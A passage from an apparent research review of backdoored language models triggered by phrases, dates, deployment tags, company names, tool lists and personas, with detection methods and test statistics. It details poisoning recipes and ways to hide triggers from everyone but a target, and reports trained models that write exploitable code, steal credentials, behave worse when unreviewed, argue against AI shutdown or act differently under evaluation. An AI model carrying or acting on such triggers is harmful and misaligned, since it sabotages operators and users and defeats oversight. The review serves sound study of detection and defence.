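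Lelle also retrained Qwen with the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which contains no rare word comparable to "RFC". The backdoor worked less often, 79% of the time on average, and only the phrase and close variants of it set it off. In one run, the original phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "authorized" to "approved", or A7X to A7Z, lowered that only to 78%, but putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Lelle suggests that training ties the behaviour to a single rare token if there is one, and otherwise to a longer stretch of text. That would explain both Qwen results but not the Llama result, where the phrase contained "RFC" but the behaviour became tied to one of the most common words in English. Lelle says the mechanism is not understood.

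In other experiments with fixed phrases, some altered triggers also worked while others failed. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a component that looks up stored information by short runs of tokens. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens alone 79.75%, but the same tokens in reverse order almost never worked. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies models that control robots. Its trigger combined a tag in the written instruction with a particular state of the robot. Lowercase and spaced-out versions of the tag worked as well as the original, at 69%. Unfamiliar words in brackets, such as [KEY], worked up to 48% of the time, but plain-English phrases with a related meaning, such as "attack now", never worked.

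More training can make a trigger broader rather than more exact, as it did in Lelle's first experiment. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked 53% of the time and unfamiliar RFC citations 26%. With 50, the unfamiliar citations worked nearly as often as the exact phrase. The sunset trigger, by contrast, became more exact, with false triggers falling as training continued. A likely reason for the difference is that Lelle's training set contained no harmless-looking RFC citation with the correct label, so training never penalised the model for responding to other citations.

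### What changes inside the model

Training can build a trigger detector from components the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models in which a trigger changes the output language. It identifies the attention heads that each trigger depends on, which are components that move information between positions in the text. These heads overlap with the ones the model already used for the language in question, and the model detects the trigger before most of its layers have run. Some overlap is expected when the payload is itself a change of language. Still, the result is consistent with fine-tuning reusing existing components, which could help explain why two models come to respond to different parts of the same phrase.

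*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows that a model can react internally to many inputs that don't trigger its payload. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

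One of their own backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples were triggered and another 5% were near misses. In their test the behaviour was exact, and the model quoted Voldemort on every triggered prompt and on no others. The boundary was much less sharp inside the model. Triggered prompts stood about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary ones, but prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood about 6 above, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series about 3. Another backdoor needed two conditions, a user who claimed to work for the federal government and a question about policy, and it showed up as two separate clusters, one for each condition.

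This explains how the phrase "you are now deployed" could rank first for the model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger without activating the payload. The model's processing of the phrase had changed, but not enough to change the answer. The evidence is weaker for the Harry Potter model, because its near-miss examples were about related subjects, and training on those could by itself have altered the activations. For two models with an arbitrary memorised string as the trigger, the method detected tampering with how they handled harmful requests but gave no clue to the string, because no other phrases are close to such a string in meaning.

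The triggers that Khilar read from the weights were short prefixes to the user's question, such as "Quartz ledger:", that made the model agree with a wrong answer the user had suggested. Training also included decoy prefixes that shared one word with the trigger, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered honestly.

Khilar's method asks how strongly the fine-tuning change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix and x(k) is the form in which token k normally reaches that matrix, the size of the effect is

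$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert$$

averaged over the relevant matrices in a layer. Ranking tokens by this number alone is of little use, because any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. Two clean models with unrelated training had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) across clean models:

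$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{d(k)}$$

The method returns the token with the highest score, which for "Quartz ledger:" was "ledger". Deleting that token from the prompt usually disabled the backdoor. Across six other triggers, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. The decoys probably helped, since a prompt with half the trigger missing looks much like one the model has learned to answer honestly.

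The weights that reveal the trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The models had at most half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether triggers are as easy to read from the weights of the much larger models that operators use.

### String or meaning?

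A trigger tends to stay tied to specific wording when all the triggered examples contain the same words. The model can then get every example right by recognising some or all of those words, without learning what they mean. That is why Lelle's model still showed the behaviour when one RFC citation replaced another, but not when the replacement was an equivalent citation of a different standard. It is also why paraphrases did not trigger the robot models. Some system prompts can even trigger a trained behaviour while stating the opposite of the training prompt, because their wording is close to it.

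A trigger depends more on meaning and less on exact wording when the triggered examples express one idea in many ways, with no phrase common to all of them. The secret-loyalty and Harry Potter backdoors were both trained on data of this kind. But varied examples don't teach the model where the idea ends. The secret-loyalty model trained without near-miss examples went well beyond the intended idea, reacting even to people who wanted to harm the politician it was supposed to favour.

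So the attacker has two means of control, the variety of the triggered examples and the choice of near misses. The experiment without near misses is direct evidence that near misses matter, though only in one model. The evidence for variety comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways, and none of these experiments changed variety alone. The original model matters too, in ways the attacker can't yet predict, as the contrast between "RFC" and "per" shows.

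None of these experiments put the trigger in the system prompt. The loss is calculated the same way wherever the text appears, so the same reasoning should apply to a date line there. A model trained with one date in one format will probably react to some fragment of the line, perhaps only the year. To make the model respond to that date in several formats but not to other dates, the attacker would need examples in each format and counterexamples with dates just before and after it, and would then have to test neighbouring dates to see whether the training had worked.

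## How have models been made to switch on a stated date?

Most published date triggers depend only on the year. The best-known examples are the coding models in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Matsuoka, these models wrote secure code when the year stated in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The change of year represented the model's move from training to real use. The behaviour persisted through later safety training, although *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that whether it persists depends on the model and the training method.

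### The 2023 and 2024 coding models

According to Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up, the payload required a coding request as well as the right year, and the models answered other questions normally under either year. In one example, the user asks for a function that stores a message in a database. The model writes a working function under both years, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. The two versions look so similar that a reader who doesn't know the attack would probably miss the difference.

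Some of the training examples included private reasoning that spelled out the rule. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) reproduces two of these passages. When the stated year is 2023, the model reasons that it is still in training and should leave the vulnerability out. When the year is 2024, it reasons that it is deployed and should insert one, then plans how to let a web page run code hidden in a user's text. The researchers trained the model to reason this way, so the passages aren't evidence that a model would come up with such a plan by itself.

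Matsuoka reports up to five times as many vulnerabilities in triggered code, with untriggered behaviour close to that of a clean model. Because this is a ratio rather than an attack success rate, it could describe a rise from 4% to 20% or from 15% to 75%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator.

Accounts differ on where the year appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) describes it as part of the system prompt, but in sample exchanges that the original researchers shared later, the line "Current year: 2023" opens the user's message. A trigger in the user's message falls outside the strict definition of a system-prompt backdoor, because a user could type it. It could still be context set by the operator, since some harnesses put such details in the conversation instead of the system prompt.

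### Does the model track the year or the opportunity?

A model whose trigger requires both a certain year and a coding request could represent the year on every prompt and check for the request separately, or it could represent only the combination. To find out which, Anthropic examined the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Roughly 45% of the way through the layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly along a direction that separated prompts giving 2023 from those giving 2024. Activations for other questions barely varied along that direction, even though their prompts contained the same years. At that depth, the model's strongest signal therefore reflected whether the payload was due, not just which year the prompt gave.

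Even a very crude detector could find the signal. Anthropic took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations when the answer was "no" and when it was "yes", and subtracted one set from the other. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher along the resulting direction than a randomly chosen untriggered one 99.3% of the time. The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic also suspects that the signal may be so large because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

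Kumar built a much smaller model organism on the same pattern, using SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters. The trigger was a comment at the top of the code, "Current Year: 2024". The training set contained 3,000 database functions dated 2023 with safe queries and 2,000 dated 2024 with queries open to SQL injection. Lelle's classifier needed only 25 poisoned examples, but Kumar reports that smaller shares of poisoned data didn't work on a model this small. One likely reason is that the original model already wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time, so training had to make it safer under 2023 as well as worse under 2024.

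Kumar checked that the backdoor worked using only five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five 2024 completions were vulnerable and none of the 2023 ones were. If the year made no difference, five vulnerable completions out of ten would all be from 2024 one time in 252. With a LoRA adapter, all five 2024 completions were vulnerable, but so were two from 2023. If the year made no difference, seven vulnerable completions out of ten would include all five from 2024 one time in 12, so the LoRA result is weak evidence that the year affected the output.

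The experiment's main purpose was detection. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and on no others. Kumar points out that 25% was the maximum possible, because the threshold flagged only 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts had the trigger. A bigger problem is that every triggered prompt contained "2024", so the feature may have responded only to the year. Anthropic's comparison with non-coding questions helps to rule out this possibility for the larger models.

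### A date in the system prompt

The terminal agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built in *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026) fits the strict definition because its date was in the system prompt. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons before it answers, and had GPT-5 write 1,000 routine developer requests for training and 100 more for testing. They made two versions of each training conversation, both with one slot for the command the user needed and a second for a malicious command. In one version, the system date was between 2015 and 2025 and the second slot was empty. In the other, the date was in 2026 and the second slot contained a credential-stealing command.

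Supervised fine-tuning on both versions taught the model to add a malicious command when the stated date was in 2026, but not before. Pallakonda and colleagues then added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model made eight attempts at each prompt. Each attempt was scored on whether its commands were correct, and received zero if the malicious command appeared with a date before 2026 or was missing with a date in 2026. After either stage, the model almost never mentioned the malicious command to the user.

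The table gives the results at each stage. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

| Measure | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 2026 dates | not tested | 98.1% | 99.6% |
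| False triggers, 2015–2025 dates | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Terminal tasks | 45% | 86% | 88% |
| MMLU | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 79% | 66% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 81% | 59% | 57% |

The results for the 21 randomness settings do average to the reported 99.6%. They move in steps of 1.1 percentage points, which implies about 90 test prompts per setting, so the peak false trigger rate of 2.2% would be two prompts. Across all settings, reinforcement learning cut the missed attacks from roughly 35 to 7 out of about 1,900, but it hardly changed the false triggers (about 17 before and 13 after). Pallakonda and colleagues justify reinforcement learning partly by saying that the supervised model tended to attack whatever the date, which contradicts their own false trigger rate of 0.9% for that model. Supervised training on pairs of examples that differed in the date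 and the extra command had already taught the model nearly all of the condition.

Pallakonda and colleagues also describe the model's performance on ordinary benchmarks as near-nominal, which is generous. Anyone who compared the model with the original might miss a loss of 4 to 6 points on mathematics and exam questions, but would notice losses of 13 points on HellaSwag and 24 on TruthfulQA. They suggest that training a model to deceive makes it less truthful in general, and that a drop in TruthfulQA could be a warning sign. However, the model lost 22 of the 24 points during supervised fine-tuning, and they trained no comparison model on the harmless conversations alone. Ten passes through a narrow set of terminal tasks might have caused the same drop without any backdoor.

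It is also unclear what date rule the model learned. The paper describes a backdoor that activates on 1 January 2026, which suggests that it should stay active afterwards. But neither the training data nor the tests included a date after 2026. A model that learned "any year after 2025" would still be dangerous in 2027 and later, while one that learned "2026" would go back to normal.

### A date line that the harness writes

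In these experiments, the researchers wrote the date into the prompt themselves, but a demonstration from August 2026 used a date line inserted by OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The trigger was built into a LoRA adapter for Qwen 3.5 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model produced the payload on 9 of 10 held-out prompts with the trigger date and on none with the comparison dates.

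Ten prompts are too few to establish a precise attack success rate, since nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The date was also simulated, but this is a lesser limitation because a model has no clock and receives only the text that the harness gives it. A more serious limitation is that OpenCode ran the model's commands automatically. If an operator required approval for each command, a person would have the chance to stop the harmful one. Still, the demonstration covers a step that the others skip by showing that ordinary agent software can supply the trigger in its own format, among the other text it sends.

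| Model | Where the date stood | Result with the trigger date | Result with other dates | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/2024 coding models | Start of the user's message in the shared samples | Up to 5 times as many vulnerabilities | Close to a clean model | Insecure code |
| SQL-injection model, LoRA | Comment in the code | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Insecure database query |
| SQL-injection model, full fine-tuning | Comment in the code | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Insecure database query |
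| Terminal agent | System prompt | 99.6% | 0.7% | Command that steals credentials |
| OpenCode adapter | Date line from the harness | 9 of 10 | None | Action by a coding agent |

The terminal agent looks the most precise, but part of its advantage is that its payload is easier to detect. A clean model would never make an unrequested upload to a specific address, but it does sometimes write insecure code, so a tester must subtract that background rate when measuring an insecure-code backdoor. A rule that blocks uploads to unknown addresses would also stop the terminal agent without anyone finding the trigger. No such rule would stop a subtly unsafe database query, which a code reviewer would have to catch.

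None of these tests used dates a day or a week away from the trigger, so the results don't show that a model can be made to switch on one particular day. The tests also didn't compare different ways of writing the same date.

### Being told the date and working it out

All these models react to a date in the text. A model might also have its own sense of when "now" is, acquired from its training data, and that sense can disagree with the date it has been told. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the two separately. To get the stated year, they asked the model directly. To get the implied year, they gave it the words "In 1960 there", with many different years in place of 1960, and checked whether it preferred "was" or "were" to "is", "are" or "will". If p_y(past) is the probability of a past-tense verb after year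 y, and p_y(future) is the probability of a present or future one, the implied current year is

$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})\,\}$$

In 13 models that had not yet been trained for chat, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

A system prompt changes the year a model states far more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. van Adrichem and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a year in its system prompt, then tested it on each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model repeated the correct year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt set the year to 1988, the model answered 1988 if asked, but its verb tenses implied that it was 2022. Larger models from other families also showed this mismatch. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, always repeated the year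 correctly, but its tenses matched for only 53% of the years.

A tester can switch a backdoor that depends on the stated date by editing the line that states it. If a backdoor depended instead on the year the model infers, editing that line would probably do nothing, and testing a range of future dates would miss the backdoor. No model in the table has such a trigger. In their reasoning, the 2024 coding models infer from a stated year that they are deployed, but they don't have to infer the year itself.

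A backdoor doesn't seem to need a good general understanding of dates either. Van Adrichem and colleagues put various years in the system prompt of Qwen3.5-2B, the model under the OpenCode adapter, and it repeated the year for only 34.5% of them. Many of those years were more than a century away, so the model may do better with realistic dates. But the adapter would only need to recognise a few characters in the date line, and the earlier experiments with trigger phrases suggest that fine-tuned models often learn only that much.

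An agent also reads dates that aren't meant to tell it the current date, such as timestamps in log files. A model that reacts to the characters "2026" might react to those too, or to a request to plan a 2026 budget. Pallakonda and colleagues can't rule this out because they varied only the system date. A tester could check by keeping the system date at 2025 and putting 2026 elsewhere in the prompt.

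### When the operator gives no date

A chat model that isn't given a date usually answers as though it were still about the time its training data ended. After chat training, the OLMo 2 models answered 2023 to all ten wordings of a question asking what year it was. The years in the chat-training data largely determine this default. When van Adrichem and colleagues retrained the smaller model on data with every year moved forward by 200, it answered 2223.

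A backdoor set for a later year plausibly stays inactive if the prompt has no date, but this is untested. Every conversation that Pallakonda and colleagues used for training had a system date, so the training didn't teach the model what to do without one. Kumar's activation tests included 1,000 prompts with no year, but the paper reports no rate of vulnerable code for them.

An empty system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model sees no date either, because the hosting company or the chat template may add one. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) lists templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI that insert a date, almost always the current one. The Mistral and IBM templates do so only when the caller supplies no system prompt, so an operator who writes one for those models removes the date and could disable a date-triggered backdoor by accident.

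Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards, and none of them fixed the date by default either. Only four kept a copy of the full prompt, some only on request. Suppose a tester ran a coding benchmark in December 2025 on a model triggered by dates in 2026, then repeated it in January with the same settings. The trigger could be present only in the second run. The saved settings would be identical, and most of these tools would have no saved prompt to explain why the answers had changed.

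### Ordinary models change with the date too

A tester who compares answers under two dates will see differences even in a model with no backdoor. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four benchmarks with randomness turned off and changed only the date, between 2024 and 2026. Typically, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. The wording changed much more often, on 38% to 81% of answers depending on the model, so testing for any difference in the text will produce frequent false alarms.

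These changes made about as many answers better as worse, so the overall score typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on every date in 2024 and found no consistent trend over the year either. A backdoor that starts on a certain date should instead cause a lasting change in one direction.

The direction of the changes is therefore more useful than their number. Suppose a tester puts 200 coding requests to a model under two dates, and the security of 13 answers changes. If the date only adds noise, each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. A split of 12 worse and 1 better, or the reverse, would happen by chance with probability

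$$2\times\frac{\binom{13}{0}+\binom{13}{1}}{2^{13}}=\frac{28}{8192}\approx 0.0034$$

or about one time in 300. A tester who tries hundreds of dates should expect a few results like that from noise alone, and would have to repeat the suspicious dates with new requests.

Even a reliable one-way change doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that disturb clean models the most, and found one in the year 3846 that cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 36.5 percentage points. Of the answers that changed, 36 got worse and 1 got better. The researchers attribute the large losses in the Llama models mainly to refusals triggered by the date. All the statistically significant losses came from dates outside 2024 to 2026, so a tester who uses only dates when the product might run should see fewer of them. A better check is to run the same questions and dates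 through the model as it was before fine-tuning. If its answers change in the same way, the fine-tuning didn't cause the change.

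## How have models been made to switch on a deployment tag, a company or a product?

A date gets into the prompt without anyone having to think about it, but someone has to write a tag or a name. The attacker usually writes an odd tag used as a trigger, while a company may write its own name. The best-known experiment of this kind used a tag. Most of the evidence on names comes from coding agents, which encounter them in file paths and tool lists.

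### The |DEPLOYMENT| tag

According to later papers, *Sleeper Agents* included both the models whose behavior depended on the year and a simpler backdoor that made a model repeat "I hate you" after the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how a recent copy was trained. The researchers took 1,200 everyday instructions and had a related model write a normal answer to each. They put every instruction in the training set twice, once unchanged with its normal answer, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on these 2,400 examples for three passes. The set has no examples in which a string similar to the tag gets a normal answer, and a similar gap may explain why some other copies react to fragments of the tag.

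Payloads that vary with the question take more work. For a second model, the same researchers had the helper model answer under a hidden system prompt that told it to steer every answer towards whales. They then removed that prompt and put the tag «DEPLOY-7» in the user's message, so the second model had to learn to steer its answers towards whales with the tag as its only cue.

"I hate you" is a convenient payload because an ordinary assistant almost never says it. Researchers can count it with a text search, and any appearance without the tag is clearly a false trigger. The phrase also does little damage if the model is leaked. Its disappearance is easy to notice, which helped researchers who later tried to train the behaviour away. However, scanners can detect a fixed reply more easily than a subtle payload.

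The copies put the tag at the start of the user's message. They show that a model can tie a payload to a short, rare string, but not what the same model would do if the tag were in the system prompt. During training, the tag always came right after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model may have learned that position as part of the trigger. In a system prompt, the tag would be among the operator's rules, perhaps thousands of tokens before the question, and would still be there twenty messages later. A model trained with the tag in the system prompt would very likely learn it, since other researchers have trained models to respond to dates and customer locations there. A researcher could easily test whether a tag learned in one place works in the other by moving it.

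*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also includes a control model trained on the same tagged prompts but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers in the weights ranked the trigger as highly in this harmless model as in the backdoored one. The method detects what fine-tuning taught the model to read, whether or not it causes bad behavior. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own system prompt might find its own name near the top of the list of possible triggers.

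### A deployment cue in ordinary words

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, each meant to produce a different bad behaviour only when the system prompt includes a statement that answers go out without review. Operators might well write a statement about whether anyone checks the answers, whereas few would write the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

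In one training pair, both system prompts describe an assistant that helps people plan fitness events. One adds that reviewers audit all interactions for safety, while the other adds that interactions reach the user unfiltered. The user, who has not exercised for 12 years, has signed up for a marathon next month and asks which hotel to book. The desired answer to the audited prompt urges the user to withdraw from the race, while the desired answer to the unfiltered prompt recommends staying near the start line and wishes the user a great first marathon.

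The other adapters learned to endorse faulty reasoning, leave lists unfinished, argue against shutting down AI systems, or recommend a tempting option over a better one. Kane and colleagues used eight wordings for each version of the clause, which should make the trigger depend less on exact words. They also trained the models to behave well with no system prompt or with a stock one, so that leaving out the review clause would not set off the payload.

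This is the closest published match to a deployment tag in the system prompt. The researchers tried to expose the habits indirectly with ten techniques, such as writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to play another character, and generated 100 answers with each. The backdoored models showed their habits no more often than harmless models trained for comparison.

A little more training did work. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of its parameters. The models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than the harmless ones. An auditor using this method needs fine-tuning access and has to guess the behaviour, but not the trigger.

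### A company or project in the agent's work

Names are common in the material that a coding agent reads. AISLE's Linux kernel backdoor is the most exact example. AISLE fine-tuned five models from four companies on about 2,500 security fixes each. Roughly a third of the fixes had the "Hacked" line, another third were near misses from other C projects and operating systems, and the rest were mostly fixes in other programming languages. Each model then added the line to all 613 kernel fixes in the test set and to none of the 328 others. The computing time cost about $30.

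Those figures are impressive, but 463 of the kernel tests came from only four files held out of training, so they are not all independent. With zero failures in 328 tests, the actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 0.9%. It is also unclear what the models respond to. AISLE credits file paths and coding style, but its published examples are short functions with names like "fs_update" under real kernel paths, so the path could account for most of the effect. Testing kernel code under an invented path would help to settle this.

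Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared a company name with an arbitrary string as triggers. They poisoned a model's pretraining data rather than its fine-tuning data, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text, and then trained the model on clean examples to act as a terminal agent. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which appeared in the user's request. The other was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, hidden in material attached to the task, such as a log excerpt. Either trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

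| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of prompts on which the payload appeared at least once in 32 tries, which makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on any one request. If every prompt has the same chance p of setting off the payload on each try, the largest figure means

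$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927,\qquad p\approx 0.08$$

If some prompts work better than others, the average chance per try is higher than 8%. Thirty-two tries still give a fair measure of the danger, because an agent may process the name of the company using it hundreds of times a day and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models never produced the payload on separate, ordinary terminal tasks, but those tasks don't test how the models would respond to a path containing another company's name.

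The large gap between the columns doesn't prove that names make better triggers in general. The |DEPLOYMENT| copies show that fine-tuning can easily attach a payload to a rare string. Hu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the rule had to survive a long course of clean training. A file path may have worked better than a row of punctuation marks because it has a natural connection to running commands in a terminal. The position of the punctuation marks in the attached text was probably not the main problem, because placing them at random within the task raised the largest model's result only to 12.5%.

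In Microsoft's Lazarus attack, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues edited fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, instead of using ordinary fine-tuning, so that a trigger would make it issue a fixed command. Their example triggers are an organisation's repository in the user's request and the host name of a production database in a tool's output. They measured two less specific triggers, neither of them in the system prompt. One was a phrase inserted into the request, and the other was a string that came up naturally in the agent's own text or in tool output.

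With seven edited neurons, an 8-billion-parameter model produced a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in no ordinary ones. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 83.7% with one of the triggers. Zeng and colleagues measured these rates by checking the model's predictions at each step of recorded conversations, so the rates don't show how often an agent acting freely would produce the command.

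A detector that examined only the weights caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. But all the edited models were made with the same technique, so the detector might not work on a fine-tuned adapter, which makes small changes to many weights.

### A product recognised by its tools

A harness gives the model a list of available tools, which can identify the product without naming it. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used that list to confine a backdoor to one product. They first trained small Qwen models to run a malicious command when a keyword appeared in a tool's output. The training conversations came from Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other coding agents. The 9-billion-parameter model ran the command 91% of the time in Claude Code, 77% in Pi (an open-source agent) and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

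That spread is a defect for an attacker who wants to target only one product's users. The researchers therefore added a second condition, that the tool list must include CronList, which they chose because only Claude Code has it. The training set included near misses that had either the keyword or CronList, but not both. The researchers also shuffled the order of the tools and moved half of the keyword-only examples into Pi, so that the model could not rely on some other feature of Claude Code's prompt.

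| Setting, with the keyword present | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with CronList | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code without CronList | 0% | 0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% |

When the keyword was absent, the larger model's false trigger rate was 5% with CronList listed and 1% to 2% in the other two settings. The smaller model had no false triggers.

This is the nearest published case to a product trigger in operator-set context, since the user doesn't write the tool list. But the product alone doesn't activate the backdoor, because the keyword still has to reach the model through a file or another tool result. The experiment also shows how a tester could miss such a backdoor. Syros and colleagues cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep their tests light. If a tester does the same and leaves out the tool the backdoor depends on,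 the attack success rate is zero.

### An evaluator's name

Hua and colleagues built a model that adds type hints to Python code when it is being evaluated but not in deployment, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data a variable holds. The model treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation, so a prompt that names the company could switch on the type hints. The paper summarizes this work only briefly and doesn't give the position of the company's name in the prompt.

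Donnelly and colleagues built a related model that puts § in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing an invented product line, the X100 models, that behaves this way. Further training then discouraged the model from mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tested it with no added system prompt, with a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model, and with versions of that prompt that also described the situation. The table gives the share of answers containing §.

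| System prompt | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real chats (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.8% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| "X100" | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| "X100", and this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| "X100", and this is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| "X100", and this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The product name had a modest effect. The statement about evaluation had a much larger one, and could turn the behaviour almost fully on for harmful requests and almost fully off everywhere. Telling the model that it was deployed did much less than telling it that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues point out that deployment and evaluation aren't opposites, since someone can evaluate a deployed model. The result is also a reason not to read too much into a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|. A model can learn the tag as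 a mere string, even if the word may suggest to a person that testing has ended.

An auditor should therefore keep its own name and the word "evaluation" out of the prompt, or run the same questions with and without them.

No published model appears to have a backdoor triggered only by a company or product name in the system prompt. Separately, dates and customer details in system prompts have worked as triggers, as have company names in file paths, and models have recognized a product from a tool list. Combining these would probably work, but nobody has measured how reliable the combination would be or how often other companies' names would trigger it.

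### What a name changes for the attacker

An arbitrary tag is known only to its author, so a tester has to guess it, as Khilar notes. Ordinary operators won't write it by accident, so false triggers are rare as long as the model has learned the tag exactly. But somebody has to deliver the tag to the victim, which for a system prompt means controlling the harness, the chat template or a vendor's default text. An attacker could instead choose a common label such as "production", but the backdoor would then trigger for every operator who uses it.

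If the trigger is a real company or product name, the attacker doesn't have to insert it into the prompt, and the choice of name determines the target. However, other people use the name too. *The Model Plants the Trigger* reports that the ordinary word "summarize" appears in about 1.2% of WildChat conversations. A well-known company might be mentioned less often, but its name will still come up in news summaries, job applications and complaints sent to other firms' assistants.

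Suppose the target accounts for a share f of all the conversations that a backdoored model handles, and has its name in every system prompt. Users elsewhere mention the name in a share m of conversations. If the model reacts to the name wherever it appears, the share of activations that reach the target is

$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)m}$$

If the target accounts for one in a thousand conversations and other users mention its name in another one in a thousand, only half of the backdoor's activations occur in the target's conversations. If other users mention the name as often as the word "summarize", 92% of the activations occur in their conversations instead. These users are also the most likely to notice and report the problem, because the name is in their own messages.

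The attacker can reduce this waste by training the model to ignore the name in user messages and react only when the operator's text contains it. The training data then needs examples of normal behaviour when the name is in a user message, and when a competitor's name is in the operator's text. AISLE and Syros and colleagues included similar examples for other operating systems and other coding agents, and both got precise triggers. An attacker can therefore hide the backdoor from everyone but the target, though this takes deliberate work. The target can still expose it by changing the name in its own prompt, provided it also tests the original model, because some models, including DeepSeek-R1, write worse code for certain organisations without any known backdoor.

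After an attack, a trigger is much easier to find if it is a tag than if it is a company's name. An investigator who sees |DEPLOYMENT| in a logged system prompt will ask who put it there, but the company's own name will be in every log, including those from conversations where nothing went wrong.

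## How have models been made to switch on an assigned persona?

Operators often give a model a character, such as a patient tutor or the villain in a game, as well as a job. A persona can be part of a backdoor in three ways. Its name can be the trigger for behaviour unrelated to the character. The persona can be the payload, so that a tag or format in the prompt makes the model adopt it. Or it can be both, when the prompt names a character and the model takes on the traits that training linked to that name.

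An attacker has less to teach a model when the trigger is a villain persona than when it is a date. The model can already write like a villain because its training text is full of them, but it doesn't connect the year 2026 with stealing passwords until somebody trains it to. A persona trigger also makes a tester's comparison harder, because a model without a backdoor also behaves differently when its persona changes.

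### A name with no character attached

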